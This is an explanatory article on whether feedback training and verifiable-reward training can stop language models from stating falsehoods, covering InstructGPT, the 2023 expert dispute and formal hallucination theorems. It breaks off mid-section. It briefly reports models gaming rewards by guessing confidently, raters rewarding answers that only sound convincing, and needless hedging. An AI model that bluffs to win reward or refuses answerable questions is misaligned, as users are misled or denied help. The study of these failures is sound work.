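# Can feedback and trial-and-error training remove falsehoods from AI outputs? The limits set by human feedback

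## What is feedback training, and why was it expected to stop AI falsehoods?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that write text one small piece at a time. Developers build them in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. During post-training, which covers everything afterwards, developers shape how the model answers people. Feedback training is the part of post-training in which the model produces an answer, a person or an automatic check scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

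Language models also state things that are not true, and they often sound fluent and confident when they do. In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, some of the people who had built it expected feedback training to fix this, perhaps completely. Other prominent researchers thought that no amount of feedback could. Deciding between these views requires knowing what each stage of training does to a model.

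### What pretraining rewards

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Yann LeCun (2024) said in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, that one model was trained on ten trillion tokens. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much text.

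A model that predicts this much text well has to learn a great deal about the world. But the training score measures how closely its predictions match the text, so it rewards truth only where the text is true. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, a page on the website of the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example from legal writing. Where a real brief cites a precedent, an invented citation in the right format matches the text much more closely than the honest sentence "I don't know the precedent", so training on next-word prediction favours the invention.

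### Kinds of falsehood

That invented precedent is a guess about an unknown fact. ChatGPT also guessed when the journalist Craig Smith asked it about himself. It named his profession and newspapers correctly, but credited him with awards he never won. Hallucination is the usual word for a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently instead of answering "I don't know." Declining to guess is called abstention.

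Other falsehoods have different origins. A model can repeat a misconception because it appears many times in the training text; researchers call this an imitative falsehood. A model can also make a reasoning mistake even when it has all the facts. In the forum thread *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one participant describes a chess game in which GPT-4 played legal and decent moves for about thirty moves, then lost track of the pieces and proposed three moves, all illegal.

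Finally, a model can make a statement that contradicts what it otherwise represents as true. When OpenAI's researchers asked an early model why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and replied that some experts believe the sock helps the brain out of its altered state. The same model would presumably have said no if asked directly whether socks are food.

The role of feedback depends on the cause of the falsehood. People can't supply every fact a model lacks, so the realistic aim for unknown facts is to train the model to abstain. A misconception will survive if the person judging the answer shares it. Reasoning mistakes can often be checked mechanically. Optimism about feedback seems most natural when the model already has the correct information, because training only has to bring it out.

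### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

The 2023 dispute centred on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set out the version that became the standard in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They applied it to GPT-3, a pretrained model, and named the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors served as raters, who judge a model's answers to supply the training signal.

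The raters first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts themselves, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, uses the same next-token method as pretraining but on a small, carefully chosen set of text.

Next, for some 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine model answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair yields a preference label, a record of which answer the rater judged better. To save money, the team had a single rater label most comparisons. When two raters judged the same pair, they agreed about 73% of the time.

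From these labels the team trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward r. The link between rewards and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes the probability that answer A beats answer B the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward would change nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(the chosen answer beats the rejected one).

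In the last step the reward model stands in for the raters. The language model writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards high scores. What it maximises, on average over prompts and answers, is

r(answer) − β · log( p_new(answer) / p_start(answer) )

where p_start is the probability that the supervised model gave to the answer and p_new the probability under the model in training. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting point, and β sets its strength. It is there because the reward is only an estimate, "at best correlated with downstream quality" in the words of RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*. Training too hard on it leads to over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

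An example with made-up numbers shows how much this training can change a model's answers. Suppose a user asks for the birth year of a minor poet, and the model has no record of it. Answer A is "I don't know", and answer B is an invented year. Before feedback training, the supervised model gave A 20% of the time and B 80%. Seven raters in ten prefer A. The reward gap that fits their choices is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847, because 1/(1 + e^(−0.847)) = 0.7. If the optimisation finds the best trade-off between reward and penalty, it multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.847/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. With β at 0.5, that factor is 5.4 and the model abstains 58% of the time. With β at 0.2, the factor is 69 and the model abstains 95% of the time.

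So training turns a modest majority among raters into near-uniform behaviour in the model, which is why the method is attractive. But it does this whether or not the answer most raters prefer is true. If seven in ten raters had preferred the confident made-up answer, the same training at β = 0.2 would have cut abstention from 20% to less than 0.5%.

The procedure also required little computing. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. In its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI described the effect as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since training on this scale can teach a model little that is new.

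### The dispute of 2023

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, based his optimism on the same idea. In HackerNoon's *An Interview with Ilya Sutskever, Co-Founder of OpenAI*, which Craig Smith recorded shortly before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Sutskever argued that pretrained models already have all the knowledge they need about the underlying reality but don't produce good output. He said RLHF corrects this by training the model not to repeat answers that make no sense. He saw "quite a high chance" that the approach would "address hallucinations completely", but said "let's find out" about whether the model would really learn.

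Smith presented this view alongside LeCun's in an *IEEE Spectrum* article that month, *ChatGPT's Hallucinations Could Keep It from Succeeding* (2023). LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that the models' architecture was at fault and that repeated human feedback would not be enough. According to the summary by Turing Post, an AI newsletter, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, partly agreed with LeCun, saying that people learn a great deal without language. LeCun called the article very nice and repeated that AI systems need grounding in reality beyond what language can give them (LeCun, 2023).

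He also had a more mathematical argument. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Listener's notes from May 2023, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), already record the conclusion that current architectures cannot fix this. LeCun did allow feedback a role. In posts that a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), reproduces, he wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem.

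Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that if e, the chance of error per token, is 1%, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens. At 0.1%, it halves about every 700. The algebra is correct, but the formula assumes that errors are independent, that they occur at a constant rate, and that later tokens can't correct them. The last assumption is the weak one. Participants in the forum thread pointed out in reply to LeCun that a model that reasons in writing can detect and correct a wrong result, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

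Miranda proposes a model in which text is either on track or off track, with some chance of recovery at each step. With a 1% chance of going wrong and a 10% chance of recovering, the text is on track 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91%, of the time, however long it runs. Recovery therefore prevents the exponential collapse, but it does not eliminate errors. There are now proofs about whether some errors must always remain.

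One participant in the thread defended a subtler version of LeCun's point. A model that has only imitated good text has few examples of how to continue after its own mistakes, so each mistake can take it further from the kind of text it learned from. This seems right about imitation, and it is a reason to use reinforcement learning, which scores text that the model itself wrote, mistakes included. LeCun was still saying at a New York University seminar in September 2025 that such models "cannot be made factual", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

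Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected on different grounds. "This isn't fixable," she told the Associated Press (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...*). In her view, a language model only ever makes things up, and its output is correct only by chance. "By chance" is hard to reconcile with any model that answers most questions correctly. But Bender also predicted that developers can tune models to be right more often, and that the remaining failures will tend to be obscure ones, which readers are less likely to notice. This prediction could hold even if correct answers aren't due to chance. If it does, the errors that remain after tuning are also the ones that raters are worst at correcting.

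In the same article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that the problem would be in "a much, much better place" within a year and a half to two years. His forecast is weaker than Sutskever's because it allows for some errors to remain.

### Schulman's argument: copying teaches bluffing

In a lecture at UC Berkeley on 19 April 2023, John Schulman gave the most detailed account of how feedback might work. Schulman co-founded OpenAI and, according to Manke of UC Berkeley, led the reinforcement learning team behind ChatGPT. Berkeley News released the lecture as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

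According to The Decoder, a German AI news site, Schulman starts from the idea that a pretrained model contains something like a graph of facts, and that fine-tuning teaches it how to turn those facts into answers. Suppose the example answers include the genre of *Star Wars*, science fiction. The model already has that fact, so it learns to state facts it has. Now suppose they include the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, which is missing from the model's graph. The example answer, *Solo*, is true, but the model learns to give a confident title without having the fact. Correct human answers can therefore teach a model to hallucinate. The reverse error can teach it to withhold facts it has.

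The people who write the examples cannot avoid this by being careful, because they do not know what is in the graph. Copying answers from a stronger model does not help either. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, since they would imitate its confident answers without having the information behind them.

Reinforcement learning gets around the obstacle because it scores the model's own attempts, so nobody needs to list what knowledge the model has. Example answers can show a model how to express doubt, challenge a premise or admit an error, and reinforcement learning can then teach it when to do so. Attempts made without the relevant knowledge tend to fail and score badly, and Schulman thought that models have some internal signal, at least for simple questions, that distinguishes these cases.

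Schulman acknowledged gaps in this approach. A long answer is rarely all wrong; it may be a hundred lines of code with one mistake. A reward model that learns from rankings gives a poor signal about how much better one answer is than another. If seven in ten raters prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.847, whether B contains a slip or is a complete fabrication. Raters also often lack the information to check a claim, so they approve "what's convincing, what sounds right", as Schulman put it.

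### What InstructGPT showed

Some evidence already existed, but people disagreed about whether it showed that feedback training could stop falsehoods. Ouyang and colleagues had asked raters to mark invented information on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a passage, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. GPT-3 invented details in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. OpenAI correctly announced that its new models made up facts less often.

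However, this comparison leaves out the intermediate model, which had only supervised training. The paper's text gives no hallucination rate for that model, but its bar chart shows the model hallucinating less than InstructGPT. Some readers therefore drew the opposite lesson. *How RLHF Preference Model Tuning Works* (2023), for example, says that RLHF often makes hallucinations worse. The two readings are compatible because the whole procedure halved GPT-3's rate, even though its last stage, RLHF itself, reversed part of the improvement from supervised training. Raters still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of its supervised counterpart about 73% of the time.

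This result does little to undermine Schulman's argument that copying causes falsehoods. He was worried about a gap in knowledge between the rater and the model, which hardly arises in a closed-domain task because both see the same passage. The result does not settle Sutskever's claim either, because nobody had yet designed the reward specifically to reduce falsehoods. During training the team told raters to put helpfulness to the user first, and it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

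According to the InstructGPT paper's introduction, the model gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The results section more cautiously describes the gains as "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of equal size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, those trained with RLHF tended to abstain rather than confidently state a falsehood, more so than GPT-3. Feedback could evidently make a model more willing to admit ignorance, but the model also hedged when it didn't need to. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their raters had rewarded hedging because they were instructed to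 reward humility.

### Feedback without a rater

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left the company, broadened the worry about convincing answers into a general criticism of RLHF. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities* reports his comparison with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo learned from won and lost games. If its makers had used RLHF, Karpathy wrote, people would have compared perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions and picked the ones they liked, a reward model would have imitated this "vibe check", and the program would have learned to reach positions that look good to people. A Go position can look good without leading to a win, and a program trained to reach good-looking positions will find ones like that.

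The other source of feedback is an automatic check, which AlphaGo had. A training score from such a check is called a verifiable reward. The check can be an answer key for a mathematics problem, a test suite for code, or a proof checker that accepts or rejects each step. The score doesn't depend on whether a rater finds the answer persuasive, and a check can run millions of times at little cost. Such training has since grown far beyond the small final stage that InstructGPT received. In November 2025 Sutskever said, based on what people were posting on Twitter, that companies now use more computing for reinforcement learning than for pretraining (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

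Karpathy saw that this would be difficult to extend to every task, because it is far from obvious what an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke would be. Such requests are common. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that OpenAI's customers supplied for InstructGPT, while classification and question answering, for which it is easiest to imagine an answer key, made up about 18%.

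## Why do models state falsehoods, and is it unavoidable?

LeCun's formula and Bender's objection both imply that language models must state falsehoods, but neither predicts which questions a model will get wrong, or how often. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) proves a theorem that does, at least for models that have only been pretrained.

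*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper, describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### Why generating is harder than judging

The theorem connects two tasks, producing true statements and telling true statements from false ones. A language model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so anyone can use it to classify statements by accepting as true those it rates as likely and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that classifies statements badly in this way must also generate falsehoods.

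They start from a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. They assume that the training text contains no errors, which makes the model's task easier. They define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random from E. They count a statement as accepted if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

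Theorem 1 holds for any language model:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, and err_iiv is the share of test statements that it misclassifies. The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many possible errors for each valid statement. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often statements that the model would classify as valid appear in its output and how often they appear in the source text.

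As an example, suppose a language consists only of statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally common as a topic, in a 365-day year. There are 364,000 possible errors, 364 for each person. There are 2,000 valid statements, because each person has one true date and one "I don't know", though the training text always gives the date. Suppose also that 200 of the people never appear in the training text. A model that fits the text well assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to the correct date for each of the other 800. It has no information about the missing 200 birthdays, so for each of those people it spreads the same 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000.

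When used to classify dates as true or false, this model accepts the 800 true dates it has seen and rejects all others. It therefore wrongly rejects the 200 true dates it hasn't seen, which are a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. Statements it would accept make up 80% of both its own output and the source text, so δ is zero. The theorem then guarantees that at least 20% − 0.5%, or 19.5%, of the model's output is false. The actual figure is 19.9%, because the model guesses about a fifth of the time and 364 guesses in 365 are wrong.

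The proof covers the two ways of failing the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. Errors make up half the test and each is equally likely, so the same statement appears in the test with a probability of 1/(2|E|). The model therefore generates such falsehoods at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

Now suppose the model rejects true statements, like the dates for the missing 200. These make up 20% of the source text in the example, which is twice their share of the test. If δ is small, statements that the model would reject also make up about 20% of its output. Hardly any of that 20% can be true, because each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E| and only |V| statements are valid. The true ones therefore make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's whole output, and the rest of the 20% is false. Adding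 the two cases gives the theorem.

All this depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a weak measure of calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model's output contained acceptable statements more often than real text does, scaling down all of their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and further training would make that change. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this, since the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning.

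### Facts that appear only once

The example assumed that 200 people were missing. Nobody can count the people missing from a real body of text, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate the probability that the next case will be new. It is roughly the share of cases so far that have occurred exactly once.

The birthday language shows why this is plausible. About 1,600 random mentions would leave out roughly 200 of the 1,000 people, so the next mention would have a 20% chance of being of somebody new. About 320 people would appear exactly once, and 320 is also 20% of 1,600. The share has to be taken from mentions because people who appear once make up about 40% of the 800 or so who appear at all.

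Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. They proved that on arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, a calibrated pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least about the singleton rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When a person's birthday is missing from the training text, nothing in the text is connected to it, so it might as well be drawn at random after training. The model's judgements about that birthday are then no better than a coin toss, and by Theorem 1, a model that judges this poorly generates falsehoods nearly all the time.

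The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays |E_c| is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, a hundred million examples and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is 18%. With a million examples it is only about 8%, so "at least 20%" is a good approximation only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also give a learning method whose error rate is no higher than about the singleton rate, so the bound can't be made much stronger.

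The bound assumes that questions to the model come in the same proportions as in the training text. Users who mostly ask about obscure people should see more errors than the bound predicts.

The idea goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), first posted in November 2023. Its theorem covers a model that only generates statements, without answering questions or abstaining. The hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration and some small terms. For example, if half of the posts about who ate what for lunch are the only record of that lunch, about half of the lunches a calibrated model describes will be invented.

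A larger training set may not solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala pointed out that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appear exactly once, however large the collection grows. New text repeats some old facts but also adds facts that appear nowhere else. According to the *Nature* paper, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

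### Facts that recur, and letters the model can't see

Capital cities appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem sets no useful minimum error rate for them. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

Authors and publishers repeat references to books and articles on web pages, in CVs and in indexes, so the singleton rate for references should be low too. Yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues reply that the bound is only a minimum, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That seems right, but it means the singleton rate doesn't explain some of the most notorious failures.

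Theorem 1 is more general, because err_iiv counts misjudgements whatever their cause. One cause is that a model represents the problem badly. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and other models of the time did no better, with answers as high as 7. The question contains the word, so these errors don't come from a missing fact. They arise because the model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A better method can therefore remove this kind of error completely, but no method of reasoning can work out the birthday of someone who isn't in the data.

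Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, show the same problem in a simple form. They predicted each word from the previous two. Whether the sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. It can't do better than chance at choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so at least half of its answers are wrong if both sentences are equally common.

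Because the theorem assumes training text without mistakes, it leaves out imitative falsehoods, so actual error rates should be higher than the minimum.

The theorem's bound holds even if developers remove every mistake from the training text and add plenty of examples of people admitting ignorance. A model that fits its training text will output "I don't know" about as often as the writers did, and on the same sorts of questions. But, as in Schulman's argument about copying, the facts the writers didn't know have little to do with the facts the model lacks.

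### Abstention as the way out

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the announcement of the preprint, lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception and answers that models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and Vempala had given a similar warning about their own theorem, despite their paper's title. Some of the press nevertheless took the preprint as an admission that hallucinations are inevitable. The Star's *Chatbots cannot stop making up fake facts, OpenAI researchers admit* (2025) told readers to get used to them.

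The preprint's counterexample is a program with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, adds 3 and 8, and responds to everything else with "I don't know". The program never hallucinates, but it does not refute the theorem, because it is not designed to match the distribution of ordinary text and so has a large δ.

Suppose that, after pretraining on the birthday language, the model is trained to say "I don't know" for each of the 200 missing people. It still misjudges 10% of the test, because it still rejects their true birthdays. But it would now accept all of its own output and only 80% of the source text, so δ rises from zero to 20% and the guaranteed minimum rate of falsehoods disappears. The model no longer states any falsehoods, though it predicts its training text less well, since that text always gives a date. It loses very few correct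 answers, because only one guess in 365 would have been right.

This is why the theorem covers only pretrained models before correction. Post-training can make δ large. In December 2025 Vempala said, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. He and his colleagues say it persists in practice because benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

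To avoid falsehoods by declining to answer, a model has to distinguish the people whose birthdays it knows from those whose birthdays it doesn't, and DeepSeek-V3 gave dates even when the question explicitly allowed it not to. OpenAI argues that recognizing these gaps is easier than answering correctly, and that a smaller model may even have an advantage. A model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that knows some has to work out how far to trust each answer. That is true at the extremes, but useful models nearly always have partial knowledge.

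The other difficulty is that avoiding falsehoods can make a model less useful. The database and calculator would be useless as an assistant. In a different mathematical setting, Kalavasis and colleagues showed in 2025 that for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training examples either produces invalid statements or fails to cover the full range of valid ones. The loss may also be milder. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* reported Vempala's view that models with reduced calibration might write in a more formulaic and repetitive way. Little is lost when a model declines to answer questions about facts like birthdays. More is lost on questions it would get right 70% of the time, because declining to answer all of them gives up seven correct answers for every three falsehoods avoided.

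### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, concluded the opposite. They treat a model as a function that gives an output for every possible input, and the truth as another function, f, that gives the one correct output. A model hallucinates if, however long it trains, its output still differs from f's on some input. The proof requires only that a computer could calculate both functions, and doesn't involve calibration, pretraining or any particular kind of fact.

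The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It puts the models in a numbered list, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and puts all possible questions in another list. It then constructs f so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, which makes every model wrong at least once.

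A small change makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. If the correct answer to question 10 differs from the answers of models 1 to 10, and every other question follows the same pattern, then model 7 is wrong on question 7 and every question after it.

The proof is valid, but f is a strange sort of truth because its values are defined as whatever the models didn't answer. The theorem therefore shows that no model would be right in every conceivable world, but it doesn't produce a question about the actual world that a given model must get wrong. The same proof applies to any computer program that answers questions, however simple. Xu and colleagues extend the result to the real world by saying that their formal world is part of it, and this step is much weaker than the mathematics.

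Xu and colleagues make a stronger case with specific hard problems. Suppose a user asks for every string of n letters that uses only the letters a and b. There are 2^n such strings, which for n = 50 is about a thousand trillion, and no existing model could write them all out. But a model doesn't have to give a false answer, since it can say that the list is too long. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their general theorem doesn't apply to models with outside sources of knowledge, such as a search engine or a database.

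A model can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words, and on no others, would be wrong infinitely often without any user noticing. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), a reply to Xu and colleagues, makes the same distinction in its title.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Scientific American that the proof appears to be accurate but is too broad to explain why particular fabrications happen. He added that the problem is more widespread than the proof shows, because models also hallucinate on simple requests. Both criticisms seem right. Looking up a birthday takes very little computation, and Xu and colleagues say their work does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computing power. The singleton bound does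 explain those cases, which makes it more useful than the more general theorem for predicting what a chatbot will get wrong.

Those who think hallucination is inevitable can reply that abstaining is also a failure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which restates the diagonal argument, calls the choice an "impossible dilemma" because a model that refuses to answer reveals its incompleteness, and a model that answers will hallucinate. The argument does show that no machine can answer everything correctly. But someone who only wants to avoid falsehoods can accept an incomplete model, as people accept a doctor who sometimes says she isn't sure.

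### Why labelled falsehoods help

So falsehoods are avoidable in principle if something tells the model when to stop. Can the model learn this from more true text, or does it need examples of false statements? Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this question in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, and their answer is probably the clearest theoretical argument for feedback.

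The setup is a list of possible worlds, each defined as the set of statements that are true in it. One of them is the actual world, but the detector isn't told which. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model can produce any given statement. After each step, it outputs a verdict on whether the model ever produces falsehoods. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, its verdict is correct and stays correct.

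Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector given only true statements can learn to spot falsehoods only if it could also work out which world it is in. In 1967, E. Mark Gold posed the problem of working out which world one is in, and Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that it is solvable only for rather special lists of worlds. Detection is therefore impossible for most lists.

A street with endlessly many houses shows the reason. Suppose a model claims of every house that somebody lives there. The detector receives statements such as "somebody lives at number 12", and never a statement that a house is empty. So far it has heard about numbers 1 to 50. Perhaps number 51 is empty and the model's claim about it is false, or perhaps number 51 just hasn't come up yet. If the detector declares the model wrong, the next statement may be about number 51, and the same problem arises with number 52. If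 it keeps waiting, it will never catch a model that really is wrong. (The paper's own example, which uses the multiples of each whole number, doesn't work, because the smallest number to turn up eventually identifies the set. The theorem does not depend on it.)

This changes if the detector receives every statement, true and false, each with a correct label. Whenever a statement is labeled "false", the detector checks whether the model can produce it. If so, it reports that the model hallucinates. Until it finds such a statement, it reports that the model doesn't. Any falsehood the model can produce will appear with its label at some point, so the detector is eventually right for every possible list of worlds.

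Karbasi and colleagues regard this as theoretical support for RLHF, and it does identify something that pretraining lacks. Ordinary training text doesn't label false statements as false, as OpenAI's announcement also notes. Raters provide this information when they reject an answer, and no amount of true text can replace it.

This support is limited, though, because the verdict concerns the model as a whole, while feedback training needs a judgement on each answer. The detector in the proof also does not generalise from its labels. It recognises a falsehood only after somebody has labelled that exact statement, and there is no limit on how many labels it may need before it finds one. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a practical detector would need.

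Even a better detector couldn't generalise across arbitrary facts. OpenAI compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets by the pet's birthday. With enough labelled photographs, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to predict a new pet's birthday. Likewise, feedback on one person's birthday doesn't help a model predict another's. It might still teach the model that a confident date for an obscure person tends to be wrong, and that abstaining is better.

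An older result comes closer to actual training. According to Kalai and colleagues, Hanneke and colleagues published an analysis in 2018 of a learning algorithm in which a judge, who could be a person, checks whether particular outputs are valid. The algorithm uses these judgements to train a model that hallucinates as little as possible. It needs only a reasonable amount of data but an impractical amount of computation.

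Karbasi and colleagues' proof also assumes that the labels are always correct, and they list mistaken labels as an open problem. InstructGPT's raters often disagreed with one another, and they recorded which answer they preferred rather than which was true.

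## Can trial and error against known answers teach a model to be right or to say it does not know?

An answer key has neither of these weaknesses of InstructGPT's raters. Whether training with such verifiable rewards removes falsehoods still depends heavily on the score given for "I don't know".

### Sampling, checking and comparing

Most of the experiments in this section use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same question, typically between five and eight, and a program scores each one against the known answer. The algorithm then calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage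 less likely.

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times. Two answers are right, five are wrong, and one is "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73, while the "I don't know" and each wrong answer get −0.58.

This training doesn't require anyone to show the model a good answer, which is what Schulman wanted from reinforcement learning. But the model can only learn an answer it already gives some of the time. If all eight attempts are wrong, they all score 0, so no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

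### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

In that example, "I don't know" got the same advantage as the five wrong answers. This favors guessing, because a guess might be right. If q is the probability that the model's best answer is right, guessing scores q on average and abstaining scores 0. Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 on average. Kalai and colleagues proved that abstaining is never the best response under a right-or-wrong score, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. Scoring wrong answers and abstentions at −1 instead of 0 makes no difference, since they still score the same.

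The same incentive affects which models developers choose to release. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors may score 5 or 6.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of this scoring on how often models refuse to answer. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and with every question they instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer. Training could cut the refusal rate by more than 80%. Afterwards, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused none of the unanswerable word problems and 1% of the unanswerable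 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

One of their problems shows what the models were doing. Somebody erases one of several consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, the rest average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. In the original problem the numbers start at 1, which makes the answer 7. Shi and colleagues deleted that detail. The trained model assumed that there were eighteen numbers and answered 37, which fits, but so does 21 if there were thirty-five numbers.

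To fix this, Shi and colleagues had another model, o3-mini, rewrite problems to make them unanswerable. They replaced 10% of the training set with these problems, on which only a refusal scored 1. Llama then refused 79% of the unanswerable word problems and 70% of the unanswerable factual questions, even though all of the training was in mathematics. Accuracy on ordinary problems mostly fell by a few percentage points, and by up to ten on one small test. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems.

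Two limitations make these results less reassuring. The five tests with answerable questions were all mathematical, so they don't show whether the models also began to refuse factual questions they could have answered. And a question with missing information is different from one whose answer the model doesn't know. On answerable problems, a refusal still scored 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing was still the best policy.

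### Charging for wrong answers

The standard remedy is to make errors cost something. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ, where λ is the penalty. The average score for answering is then

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

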